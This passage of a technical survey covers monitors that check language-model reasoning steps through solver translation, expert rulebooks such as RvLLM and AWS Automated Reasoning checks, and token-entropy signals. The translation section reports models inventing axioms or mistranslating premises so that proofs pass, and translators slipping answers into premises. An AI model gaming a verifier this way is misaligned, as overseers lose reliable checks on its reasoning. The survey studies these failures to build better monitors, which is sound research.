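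*VeryTrace* (2026), which compiles steps into a small formal language and combines several kinds of check, reports the most encouraging figures on labelled errors. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, its recall is 90.3% and its precision 89.5%, and it accepts 88.6% of the sound cases. These figures are consistent only if about half the cases are flawed, so the cases must be whole solutions rather than single steps. If one solution in five were flawed, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 66%. The grade-school part is also the easiest in the benchmark. *VeryTrace* names running time and resource use as a primary limitation.

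### What the translation loses

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) states the basic limit of all these systems. A sound solver certifies what follows from the formulas, but not whether the formulas match the text.

Some text can't be translated well into formal logic. In a reasoning path about tax law, VeriCoT stopped at the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications", because its logic can't express possibility. Lean works well for algebra and number theory but sometimes less well for geometry and combinatorics. If a system can translate 70.6% of steps and defects are spread evenly across steps, its recall can't exceed 70.6% even with a perfect prover. Defects may well be more common in vague steps that are hard to translate, which would lower the maximum recall.

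Other translations are valid formulas with the wrong meaning. A language model judged 18.6% of the Lean statements in Safe to be poor matches for their steps. If translations fail independently at that rate, fewer than one in five eight-step paths will have every step translated faithfully. The number of poor matches (5,733) is close to the number of statements left without a proof (5,792), but the published counts don't show how many statements are in both groups, and a poor match can still be provable.

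Translation mistakes are often small. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists a missing parenthesis, a dropped "for all", an invented premise, and the use of "like" and "likes" as two predicates, which a solver treats as unrelated. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a study of proofs about program loops, also reports omitted context, where the translation leaves out a bound established earlier in the text. For example, a solution might fix $x$ as positive and later state "$x^2 > 4$, so $x > 2$". The step is sound, but if the translation leaves out the bound, the step is undetermined and the monitor raises a false alarm.

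A translator can also hide an error by adding the answer to the premises. The carts question asks for the final speed, so a faithful translation leaves the speed as an unknown $v$. If the translator solves the problem and writes $v = 2$ as a premise, S4 passes without any check of its reasoning. If the translator instead copies a wrong speed from the path, the wrong step passes too. For this reason, *Sage* (2026), a system for translating mathematical statements, forbids the translator to guess answers, but it reports that answers still appeared in 2.7% of cases.

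The problem gets worse if anything rewards the translator for a successful proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. The first starts from a theorem already translated correctly, and any proof that Lean accepts will do. The second is to translate every sentence of a text faithfully, which is much harder because a model can change the meaning until the code compiles. A step monitor needs the second, because a translation that corrects S1 is useless to it even if the code compiles.

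It is less clear how often models do this deliberately, or appear to. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) found it rare when one model translated and proved in a single pass, even under conditions designed to provoke it. Splitting the work into two stages didn't prevent unfaithful results. GPT-5 invented axioms in the proving stage, which can be caught by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in the first stage, and a language-model judge failed to detect it. Finalizing the premises before any step is checked, and rejecting every axiom added later, prevents invented axioms but not mistranslated premises.

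### If the translator is a large model anyway

One objection to this approach is that the monitor was meant to be lightweight, yet it needs a large model to read every step and sometimes write a theorem about it. That model could just as well judge the step directly, without a solver.

The objection fails on accuracy in at least one setting. The LogicGraph comparison used the same model as a translator for Prover9 and as a judge, and it did far better as a translator. Translating a sentence is a narrower task than deciding whether an argument works, and it produces formulas that a person can inspect.

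The objection that logical checking takes too much computation is mostly right. Liu and colleagues estimate that checking a step takes four to eight times as many model queries as scoring it with a process reward model. Using smaller models as translators helps somewhat. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to write programs for Z3, read Z3's output and repair their own mistakes. Across 37 benchmarks, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy per attempt from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it got right in all four of four attempts from 64.1% to 91.7%. But these figures measure answers to whole problems rather than checks of individual steps, and each attempt still used about 12,700 tokens, which is a lot for a background check. *LeanPRM* (2026) avoids this computation at run time by using Lean in advance to label training data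 for a small evaluator.

The translation into a formula may still be wrong. One way to check it is back-translation, in which a model turns the formula back into ordinary language. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses such a round trip to find which translation step failed, and repairs only that step. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates the back-translated sentence into a second formula and uses a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. For formulas $F$ and $G$, this takes two more queries, one to test whether $F$ can be true while $G$ is false, and one to test whether $G$ can be true while $F$ is false. If neither is possible, the formulas are equivalent.

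A translation can pass the round-trip test even when it is wrong. Suppose the first translation of S3 drops "every", so the formula states only that this collision conserves kinetic energy. If the rest of the round trip is accurate, the second formula is equivalent to the first, and the test passes. Finding the error requires comparing the back-translation with the original sentence, and if a language model makes that comparison, the check again depends on the model's judgement.

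Another way to deal with mistranslation is to translate the problem several times. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft several plans for formalising a problem and write a program from each. It discards programs that run but are contradictory or ambiguous, then takes a majority vote among the rest. If 80% of translations gave the right verdict and their errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent when one model reads the same misleading sentence five times, and five translations take five times as much computation. Translations that aren't equivalent are still a sign that the sentence is ambiguous, and the requirements study uses such disagreement to find unclear specifications.

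The third reply is to abstain. A monitor can report "not checked" for steps it can't translate, or on which its translations disagree, and publish the share of steps it checked. This preserves precision but lowers recall, which is usually worthwhile if users will ignore the monitor after a few false alarms.

### Cheap partial checks

Recomputing arithmetic needs no large model. Gull and colleagues use SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, to evaluate every chain of numbers joined by equals signs. To allow for rounding, their program recomputes the value from the numbers shown and flags the result only if it isn't correctly rounded at the precision displayed. For $0.92979^{2/3}$, which is 0.95263 to five decimals, the program accepts 0.9526 but flags 0.95300. It applies conversion factors before it compares units, and it skips anything symbolic. It flagged none of the 6,875 calculations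 in 2,250 reference solutions.

Because the program starts from the numbers shown, it doesn't mark a step as wrong for using an incorrect value from an earlier step. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) leaves calculation errors out of its model-based step checker on the grounds that function calls can often handle them, and this seems a sensible division of labour.

The check covers little of the carts path and misses both defects. S4 contains a correct calculation, "6/3 = 2". S2, S5 and S6 give results without the numbers used to calculate them, so the check cannot recompute them unless another program reconstructs the calculations. S1 and S3 contain no numbers.

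Entailment classifiers skip the translation. They are small language models, often with a few hundred million parameters, trained on pairs of sentences that people have labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". A classifier returns one of these labels in a single quick pass. The labels correspond only loosely to a solver's three verdicts, because annotators label what a reader would ordinarily conclude, which may not hold in every possible situation. S1 is hard for these classifiers because its premises and conclusion share most of their words and the conclusion is plausible, so "entailment" is a likely output. The classifiers are also weak at multi-step arithmetic.

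These classifiers are better suited to plain conflicts between two sentences, such as S3 and a later remark that kinetic energy is not conserved here. Six steps make 15 pairs, but 50 steps make 1,225. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per pair, a 50-step path with no contradictions would produce about twelve false alarms if the classifier checked every pair. Comparing only steps that share a premise or a quantity removes most of those pairs, but could miss a conflict between distant parts of the path.

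## Checking steps against the rules of a domain

Deciding which of S3 and S5 in the carts path is false takes a rule of physics. Turning such domain rules into something a monitor can test takes five steps:

1. Choose the rules that matter for the expected questions.
2. Write each rule formally, usually as "if these conditions hold, then this follows", and describe every term in ordinary language.
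3. Map the words of a reasoning step to those terms. A language model usually does this.
4. Run the check, either with a solver's contradiction and entailment tests or with ordinary code.
5. Report the broken rule with the flag, so that a person can see the reason and dispute it.

The rule for the carts is that kinetic energy falls when moving bodies collide and stick. For a collision $c$ with kinetic energy $K$:

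$$\text{collide}(c) \wedge \text{stick}(c) \;\rightarrow\; K_{\text{after}}(c) < K_{\text{before}}(c)$$

When objects collide and stick together, as the carts in the question do, their total kinetic energy must fall. In S3, kinetic energy stays the same in every collision, which contradicts this rule, so the monitor flags S3 and names the rule. S5 gives 9 J before the collision and 6 J after, which is consistent with the rule. The order of S3 and S5 no longer matters, because the monitor compares each step with the rule and the question.

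Like most rules, this one has a hidden condition: the collision must not release stored energy, as a compressed spring could. Under that condition, conservation of momentum also gives the size of the loss:

$$K_{\text{before}} - K_{\text{after}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,(v_1-v_2)^2 = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdot 3^2 = 3\ \text{J}$$

The loss is always positive because bodies that collide have different velocities. With this formula, the monitor can check S6 as well.

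Mapping a step's words to formal terms is often the hardest part of the check. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a system that translates sentences into a logic of events over time, reached accuracies of 96.4% and 100% on its two strictest test sets. In driving law, however, its main limitation was the gap between the words of the law and the available formal terms. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reports that the reliability of such translations depends heavily on the prompt. S3 is easy to map because it uses the rule's own words. "The carts keep all their energy of motion" makes a similar mistake but would be harder to map because it shares few words with the rule.

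A large model can do some of this work in advance. In *interwhen* (2026), a model reads a policy once, writes a small checking program for each rule, and lists when to run each one. It first writes a formal specification of the rules, then a program in Lean with a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof can't show that the specification matches the policy's text, so a person still has to compare the two.

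### Four kinds of rule

| Kind | Rule | Step that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Units and dimensions | Momentum divided by mass gives a speed | "Speed is 6/3 = 2 J" |
| Physical law | Kinetic energy falls when moving bodies collide and stick | S3 |
| Medical constraint | Patients with asthma should not take beta-blockers | "Propranolol is a safe choice for this patient with asthma" |
| Legal or policy clause | Nobody may chew gum on railway premises | "Alex may chew gum on the train" |

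A program can check dimensions without a language model once it has the units. It represents each quantity by its powers of mass, length and time, so mass is (1, 0, 0), momentum is (1, 1, −1), speed is (0, 1, −1) and energy is (1, 2, −2). Multiplying quantities adds their powers, dividing subtracts them, and both sides of an equation must have the same powers. Momentum divided by mass gives (0, 1, −1), which is speed, so an answer in joules fails the check. S4 contains only "6/3", so the program must first find the units in S2 and the question.

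This check misses any error that doesn't change the dimensions. If S5 had left out the ½ and given 18 J before the collision, it would have passed. S3 passes too, because it equates one energy with another. Checking steps against physical laws can catch such errors, including the misstated rules that escaped every deterministic check in Gull and colleagues' test. But each law must include its conditions. Without "in elastic collisions", the rule "kinetic energy stays constant" would make the monitor pass S3 and flag S5.

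Medical constraints usually need a classification as well. To flag the step about propranolol, the monitor needs the fact that propranolol is a beta-blocker and the patient's condition, which the text may only imply. *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification* (Galitsky, 2026) tests logic programs for detecting answers with inserted inconsistencies. The best version had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) of 0.85 on a set of general questions. On 1,200 synthetic patient accounts, every version scored between 0.32 and 0.39, which Galitsky attributes to vague language, implied symptoms and missing context. These scores are for whole answers rather than individual steps. *A Discourse-based Tool Series for Logical Validation of LLMs* (Galitsky and Ilvovsky, 2026) proposes something closer to step checking, in which a logic engine runs a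 model's stated medical reasoning as a program and the system compares the results with the model's conclusions.

Legal clauses often have a simple logical form. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) encodes the hearsay rule as a list of conditions: the statement was made out of court, it asserts something, a party introduces it on a legal issue, and it serves to prove that the assertion is true. If a step wrongly classifies a letter as hearsay, a monitor can identify the condition that fails. An expert writes the rule, and a language model supplies only the facts of the case. Sadowski and Chudziak tested eleven models on hearsay, clinical-trial eligibility and whether a paper applies a method to a task. Overall, the approach did better than showing the model a few solved examples. The difficult part is still deciding whether the facts meet each condition,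 since lawyers argue about what a statement serves to prove, not about how to combine the conditions.

### RvLLM

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, built a general system for checking a model's output against rules that an expert supplies. The expert writes them in a small language called ESL (Expert Specification Language). A specification consists of variables, predicates with descriptions in ordinary language, and if-then rules. The ban on gum in Singapore's transit regulations becomes

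$$\text{InRailway}(x) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{ChewGum}(x)$$

where the description of "ChewGum" covers both chewing gum and trying to chew it. A rule applies to every $x$, so the expert doesn't need to write quantifiers. RvLLM then works in four stages:

1. **Interpretation.** A language model, which Zhang and colleagues call the perception agent, lists the people and things in the text and marks each predicate true, false or unknown. In one story, Alex chews gum on a train and it flies onto a stranger's shirt. "InRailway" is true of both, while "ChewGum" is true of Alex and unknown for the stranger.
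2. **Normalisation.** A program splits compound rules into rules with one conclusion each. "If A or B, then C and D" becomes four rules, from A to C, A to D, B to C and B to D. "If A, then C or D" becomes "if A and not C, then D" and "if A and not D, then C".
3. **Forward chaining.** Whenever all the conditions of a rule are true, the program adds its conclusion to the known facts, and it repeats this until nothing new follows. For Alex, it derives "not chewing gum", which contradicts the story and so reveals a violation.
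4. **Follow-up questions.** If a derived fact is new, RvLLM asks the generator about it. An answer that contradicts the derived fact counts as an inconsistency.

The last stage matters most for comparing numbers. Suppose a generator's output states that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. The specification contains the rule that if $x > y$ and $z > 0$, then $xz > yz$, but the text has no value for $z$. RvLLM skips such a rule in its stricter mode (Level-1), but in Level-2 the perception agent supplies a value, such as 10. Forward chaining then gives 151.2 > 152, and RvLLM prompts the generator with the question "Is 151.2 greater than 152?" An answer of "no" contradicts the generator's original output.

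This shows that one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. A generator that compares the original numbers correctly but gets the follow-up wrong also triggers a flag.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on three tasks. The counts for the second and third tasks below are totals across all the models tested.

| Task | Material | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit regulations | 304 scenarios, 13 models | Share of violations caught rose by 15.7 to 50.2 points | Rate rose for 6 of 13 models |
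| Number comparison | 100 questions, 13 models | 118 of 122, leaving out failed runs | 14 of 132 flags |
| Inequalities | 40 exam questions, 12 models | 45 of 144 wrong solutions | 1 of 46 flags, with right answers left out |

For the transit task, a research scientist spent three days encoding 31 of the 53 regulations. The combined system reports a violation if either the language model or RvLLM finds one, so adding RvLLM can't lower recall or the false-alarm rate. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, adding RvLLM raised recall from 37.0% to 87.2% and the false-alarm rate from 0% to 17.4%. These results compare the combined system with the model alone, so they don't show how much a second check without the rules would have improved recall.

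The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because only 24 scenarios contained no violation. The published percentages fit 23, not 24, in which case the 17.4% rate would mean four false alarms. Violations made up 92% of the test set. If they made up 5% and the error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in five would be correct.

The number comparison task shows how much the method depends on the perception agent. The same model served as both generator and perception agent, and Qwen 2.5 7B failed to produce a usable interpretation for any of the 100 questions. With the 14-billion-parameter version, 7 of the 10 flags were false alarms. A few lines of code could compare the numbers without error, so the task is useful mainly as a test of the method.

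RvLLM checks step-by-step reasoning only in the inequality task. Zhang and colleagues wrote three specifications, for factorisation, interval analysis and endpoint checking. The specifications covered the errors in 61 of the 144 wrong solutions, and RvLLM caught 45 of those. Of the 99 it missed, 83 contained errors that no specification covered. These figures are for RvLLM with DeepSeek-V3 as the perception agent. With Qwen 2.5 32B, it caught only 23.

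Zhang and colleagues scored this task only on questions where the final answer was wrong. The results therefore don't show RvLLM's false-alarm rate on sound solutions or whether it would catch an error like S3, which leaves the answer correct.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a similar service. AWS announced its general release in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow a company's rules. Language models extract if-then rules and variables from a document the customer uploads, such as a staff handbook. A report then links each rule to the sentences it came from so that a specialist can review the result.

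AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service qualify for parental leave. An employee writes that she works full time and has been there for 18 months, and a chatbot tells her she qualifies. The service translates her statement into two premises and the chatbot's reply into a claim. A solver then finds that the claim follows from the premises and the rule.

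The main results correspond to the solver verdicts for logical checks: "valid" for entailed, "invalid" for contradicted, "satisfiable" for undetermined and "impossible" for premises or rules that contradict each other. An "invalid" result lists the broken rules. A "satisfiable" result includes one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false, which helps identify the missing information. Other results cover text that is ambiguous, too complex or impossible to translate.

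Several language models translate each text independently, and the customer sets the share of translations that must agree. AWS calls variable descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description of "tenureMonths" is just "how long the employee has worked", the service may fail to convert "2 years" into 24 months. A description that specifies complete months and gives the conversion usually prevents this.

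*What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists several limits that would affect a step monitor. The service checks complete responses, so it can't follow a reasoning path as the generator writes it, though a developer could submit each finished step separately. Exponents can make it time out, which is a problem for $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, but the simpler rule that kinetic energy falls only compares two energies and needs no exponents. A "valid" result also covers only what the variables capture. In AWS's example, a student says he may submit homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The claim can pass if no variable records whether a note is genuine.

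The published accuracy figures come from Amazon's own benchmarks, and there seems to be no published independent test. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reports soundness above 99% and a near-zero false-positive rate. A false positive here is a claim that the service wrongly approves, so for a monitor it is a missed defect rather than a false alarm. A system could get this rate by approving very little, so the figure doesn't show how many sound steps it would reject. AWS also acknowledges that the translation may contain errors, and the promised guarantee doesn't cover them.

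### Exceptions and unlisted cases

Many rules outside physics have exceptions. In one of Galitsky's examples, a patient with an infection and a suppressed immune system can expect a complication, but preventive treatment can overturn that conclusion. If the rulebook states both as ordinary if-then rules, they contradict each other when the patient has been treated.

The usual remedy is to write a default rule and an exception that overrides it. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for contracts, tax law, clinical trials and a game rulebook. A language model writes the rules for a logic engine that handles priorities among them, and the engine's output helps the model decide whether a statement follows. Compared with the strongest alternative, performance rose by up to 13.2% on if-then statements and 10.2% on negations, but only up to 5.5% on exceptions. The system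 discards any rule that doesn't compile. In a monitor, losing an exception this way would make its default apply too widely and cause false alarms.

The text may also omit whether the patient had preventive treatment. Under the closed-world assumption, anything unstated is treated as false, so the default applies and a complication is expected. Under the open-world assumption, the treatment is unknown and the monitor can't reach a verdict. Sadowski and Chudziak point out that the choice makes no difference to a rule like hearsay, where every condition must hold, because a missing condition keeps the rule from applying either way. The choice matters for rules that depend on something being absent, such as defaults with exceptions.

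The same choice determines how a monitor treats a step that the encoded rules don't cover. Suppose a step says that passengers may bring a folding chair onto a train, and no encoded rule mentions chairs. If the monitor treats the rules as a complete list of what is allowed, it will flag the step, although nothing forbids it. If it treats them as a complete list of what is forbidden, it will approve the step, which is just as risky when the encoded rules cover only 31 of 53 regulations. RvLLM avoids both problems by marking unstated facts as unknown.

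A closed reading suits only lists that the field treats as complete, such as a hospital's list of the drugs its nurses may prescribe. For everything else, the monitor needs a third result, "not covered", alongside "agrees" and "conflicts". If it had only the rule about colliding bodies, it would mark S3 as "conflicts", S5 as "agrees", and S1 and S2 as "not covered".

### Missing, outdated and false rules

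A monitor doesn't flag a step that breaks a missing rule, so the people running it may assume the step is correct. In RvLLM's inequality task, missing rules caused five times as many misses as perception agent errors and other faults did combined. Publishing the share of steps covered by at least one rule would reveal such gaps, but a covered step can still break a rule that nobody encoded.

An outdated rule is harder to notice because it still produces confident verdicts. Each rule should be stored with its source and the dates it was in force, because a question about last year's taxes must be checked against last year's rule. AWS's service keeps numbered versions of a policy, so a team can edit a draft without changing the version in use.

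Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, looked for false rules by comparing their consequences with a language model's knowledge. They wrote 28 general rules about medicines and 200 facts about particular drugs. Some of the rules were deliberately false, such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". They used forward chaining to infer another 712 statements, then asked GPT-4o whether it could verify each inferred statement and, separately, whether it could refute it.

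The system found 92 contradictions, including 25 for opioids that the rules implied were non-addictive and 11 for beta-blockers that they implied were safe for people with asthma. One false rule can produce many contradictions, so 92 is not the number of false rules. GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart, which is reasonable because low doses help some patients and cause bleeding in others.

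This experiment tested whether a model's knowledge can expose planted errors in a rulebook, whereas a step monitor uses a trusted rulebook to find errors in a model's text. The method could still help to review rules before a monitor uses them. It is less suitable for finding outdated rules, because the model's knowledge may predate the latest change. The judge can also contradict itself. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT models both verified and refuted the same claim 59.0% of the time on average. The language model accounted for nearly all of the running time of almost 13 minutes, while drawing the inferences took 0.006 seconds.

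### Rulebooks that contradict themselves

Two reasonable rules can conflict in situations their writers didn't foresee. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched for such conflicts in the OpenAI Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. One rule forbids changing parts of a text that the user didn't ask to change. Another requires code intended for use to run without syntax errors. If a user submits code with a syntax error and asks the model to add comments and reply with only code, no response satisfies both rules.

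They kept the rules in ordinary language, because formal languages tend to lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must". Their system, VeriSpec, works as follows:

1. It extracts 405 rules, each with its conditions, its requirement and any related examples or exceptions.
2. It groups related rules into 32 sets, which avoids comparing more than 80,000 pairs. Each set contains only rules of equal authority, since the document already ranks the others.
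3. Claude Opus 5 examines each set five times. To report a conflict, it must describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response can satisfy both, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolves the conflict.

VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed 5 (38.5%). When the same model received the same sets of rules but listed conflicts without the three-part justification, it reported 221, and the reviewers confirmed 3 (1.4%). In most of the false reports, the rules didn't conflict because an exception, an example or the order of authority settled the matter, or because one response could satisfy both rules. When the model received the whole document, it reported 9 conflicts in one setup and 16 in another, and the reviewers confirmed none.

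The justification removed most of the false reports, but more than half of the remaining reports were still wrong. Nobody knows how many conflicts the document contains, so the method's recall is unknown. The search cost about $56, which is affordable for a review before deployment.

A formal monitor may not discover that two rules conflict until a case triggers both. AWS's *Address failed Automated Reasoning tests* lists two causes of an "impossible" result: conflicting rules and contradictory premises in the text. When the rules conflict, every step breaks one of them, so a flag is not evidence about the generator's reasoning. The monitor should report the conflict to whoever maintains the rulebook and leave the step unjudged.

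## Finding anomalies in token probabilities

A monitor can use token probabilities without interpreting the text, so it isn't limited to errors that a rulebook covers or steps that can be translated for a solver. The probabilities also require little extra computation, since the generator already calculates them to choose its next token. But they measure how likely the generator was to produce that wording, and it can assign a high probability to a false sentence.

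### Surprisal, entropy and divergence

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the generator assigned to it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.02 has a surprisal of 3.91 nats, and one with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.11 nats.

Entropy measures how widely the generator spread its probability over all possible tokens before choosing one. If token $v$ has probability $p_v$, the entropy is

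$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v .$$

Entropy is the average surprisal of the next sampled token. A choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 nats if they are equally likely.

Entropy and surprisal can differ. With a 0.9/0.1 split, the entropy is 0.33 whichever token the generator draws, but the surprisal is 0.11 for the likely token and 2.30 for the unlikely one. High surprisal at low entropy means that random sampling picked a token to which the generator gave a low probability. Sampling settings can sharpen or flatten the distribution, so a monitor should record the probabilities before the program applies those settings.

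A divergence compares two distributions. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P_v \ln \frac{P_v}{Q_v} .$$

Suppose the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. The entropy is 0.33 nats both times, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is 1.76 nats, so the reversal is detectable from the KL divergence and not from the change in entropy. KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions being compared. The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance are symmetric alternatives.

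### From token values to a step score

A monitor has to turn a step's token values into one score. For example, a hypothetical five-token step has entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 1.3, 0.5 and 0.0, in a path whose earlier steps averaged 0.2.

| Score | Calculation | Value | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 / 5 | 0.4 | Easy tokens dilute it |
| Peak | Highest value | 1.3 | Long steps score higher by chance |
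| Largest rise | 1.3 − 0.1 | 1.2 | Any sudden choice triggers it |
| Difference from the path's baseline | 0.4 − 0.2 | 0.2 | Misses an error in a path that is uncertain throughout |

Averaging over a step can severely dilute the signal from a few anomalous tokens. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li et al., 2026) measured the entropy of 45.9 million tokens from three reasoning models. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total, so a step's mean depends on a small share of its tokens. Using the peak value instead can flag sound steps, especially long ones. If 2% of the tokens in sound text exceed a threshold, independently of one another, a ten-token step has an 18% chance of containing at least one and a 50-token step has a 64% chance.

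Most published scores are variants of these four. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) scores a step by its least probable token, which is equivalent to using peak surprisal. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), which looks for factual errors in medical steps, uses the average probability of the top token at each position as one of its baselines. *MedEvo* (2026) combines the mean with the 90th percentile, which is less sensitive than the peak to a single odd token. It also measures the increase over the preceding steps. Guan and colleagues divide the average entropy of the latest tokens by the average for the whole path so far, so that one threshold can work for both easy and hard problems.

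### Predicting a wrong answer

Most of the evidence concerns whole responses. *REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 20 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each problem in MATH-500. It labelled each response right or wrong by its final answer alone, then tested how well three scores separated the two groups.

| Score for the whole response | Average, right answers | Average, wrong answers | AUROC |
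|---|---|---|---|
| Peak entropy | 3.147 | 3.787 | 0.677 |
| Largest rise between adjacent tokens | 1.912 | 2.655 | 0.724 |
| Mean entropy | 0.177 | 0.371 | 0.746 |

Mean entropy best separated right responses from wrong ones. Hard problems could explain some of this by raising the entropy of every response, so Ding and colleagues compared responses to the same problem. The model gave both right and wrong answers on 463 problems, and on 88% of these the wrong responses had higher entropy on average. Entropy therefore reflects more than difficulty, although averages over several responses are easier to separate than a single pair of responses.

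Wrong responses had lower entropy on problems that the model usually got wrong, so a monitor using entropy would have the weakest signal where errors are most common.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, counted sudden increases instead of averaging. In responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 1.7 to 3.6 times as many entropy spikes in incorrect solutions as in correct ones. They use two counts:

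$$S_{\text{burst}} = \sum_t \mathbb{1}\!\left[H_{t+w} - H_t > \tau_b\right], \qquad S_{\text{rebound}} = \sum_t \mathbb{1}\!\left[H_t - \min_{s<t} H_s > \tau_r\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A burst is a rise in entropy over $w$ tokens, and a rebound is a rise above the lowest entropy so far. In the five-token example, with $w = 2$ and both thresholds at 1, each count is 1. The final score is the average of the two counts multiplied by one plus the variance of the entropies.

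This score helps in choosing among answers. With 16 candidate solutions per problem, a vote that gave more weight to low scores reached 60.6% accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.9% for a vote weighted by mean entropy. It is less clear how to interpret the score, partly because neither count adjusts for length. A long response therefore scores higher than a short one with equally frequent spikes. Also, most tokens have almost no entropy, so the lowest value so far soon drops close to zero. After that, the rebound count is just the number of tokens whose entropy exceeds the threshold.

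*EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) averaged the token probability distributions within each reasoning step, then measured how far each step's average diverged from that of the next step or the final step. Classifiers trained on these measures predicted whether the answer was right. On MATH-500, their AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.90, depending on the generator and the classifier. The measures were barely informative on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical board examinations, where the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.68.

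They also report values of up to 1.00 on AIME competition problems, but the published accuracy and F1 scores for that generator are consistent with a test set of 24 problems with only three correct answers. The MedQA result is based on far more data.

Freja and colleagues suggest that diagnostic reasoning depends on processes that token probabilities reflect less well. Two simpler explanations are that lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions weaken the link between the answer and the reasoning, and that a medical error is often a wrong fact, which a model may state as fluently as a correct one.

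It is unclear what their measure captures. When a generator puts nearly all the probability on one token at most positions, the average distribution over a step is close to the relative frequencies of the words in it. The divergence between two steps then mostly reflects how different their words are. In the carts path, S4 is about speed and S5 is about energy, so the measure would show a large change even though both steps are sound.

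Freja and colleagues also compare their F1 score of 88.0 with the 78.7 that a language-model critic achieved on ProcessBench. The scores are for different tasks, since ProcessBench tests whether a critic can find the earliest wrong step, while their classifiers predict whether the answer is right. They call their method unsupervised, although they trained the classifiers on labels of answer correctness.

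### Locating the defective step

A signal can predict wrong answers well without showing where the error is. Suppose a generator writes two six-step paths. In the sound path, every step has a mean entropy of 0.2. In the other, every step has a mean entropy of 0.4, though only one step is defective. The mean entropy of the whole path separates the two paths perfectly, but step entropy can't identify the defective step because all six steps in that path have the same value.

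Even an AUROC calculated over steps can hide this. The defective step scores higher than the six steps of the sound path and ties with the five sound steps of its own path. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 8.5/11, or 0.77, even though the scores give no information about where in the path the defect is. A fair test has to compare steps within a path or measure changes between them.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, come closest to such a test. They measured how much mean entropy fell from each step to the next in about 2,500 ProcessBench problems with human step labels. If errors raise uncertainty, entropy should fall less, or rise, at the first wrong step. They left out later steps so that inherited errors wouldn't affect the result.

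Across five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, the AUROC for separating first errors from correct steps was between 0.49 and 0.53. The two groups differed on average by at most 0.12 standard deviations. But plots of the entropy of whole paths from the same data show correct paths settling at lower values than incorrect ones for every model and dataset. The measurements therefore give almost no support to the claim about steps, although they do support the claim about answers.

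Wei and colleagues report the AUROC only for the change in a step's mean entropy, and peak entropy or a token-level rise might do better. They also measured entropy as the five models processed solutions written by other models. The uncertainty of the model that generated the solution could be more revealing.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, measured entropy at the points where reasoning errors begin. They split reasoning paths from a 1.5-billion-parameter model into segments, which Gemini 3 Pro labelled, with human checks. Average entropy spiked at the segments where errors began, and it differed significantly between valid and invalid segments ($p < 0.001$). However, even a small difference gives a low $p$-value when there are enough segments, and they report no AUROC, recall or false-alarm rate for detecting the segments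 where errors begin.

Their labels also depend on the outcome. A segment counts as invalid only if its error prevents the right answer, so S3 would count as valid. More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the path, where entropy was higher anyway in most of the paths that Wei and colleagues plotted. The early position of these errors could explain part of the overall difference between valid and invalid segments, but probably not the spike relative to neighbouring ones.

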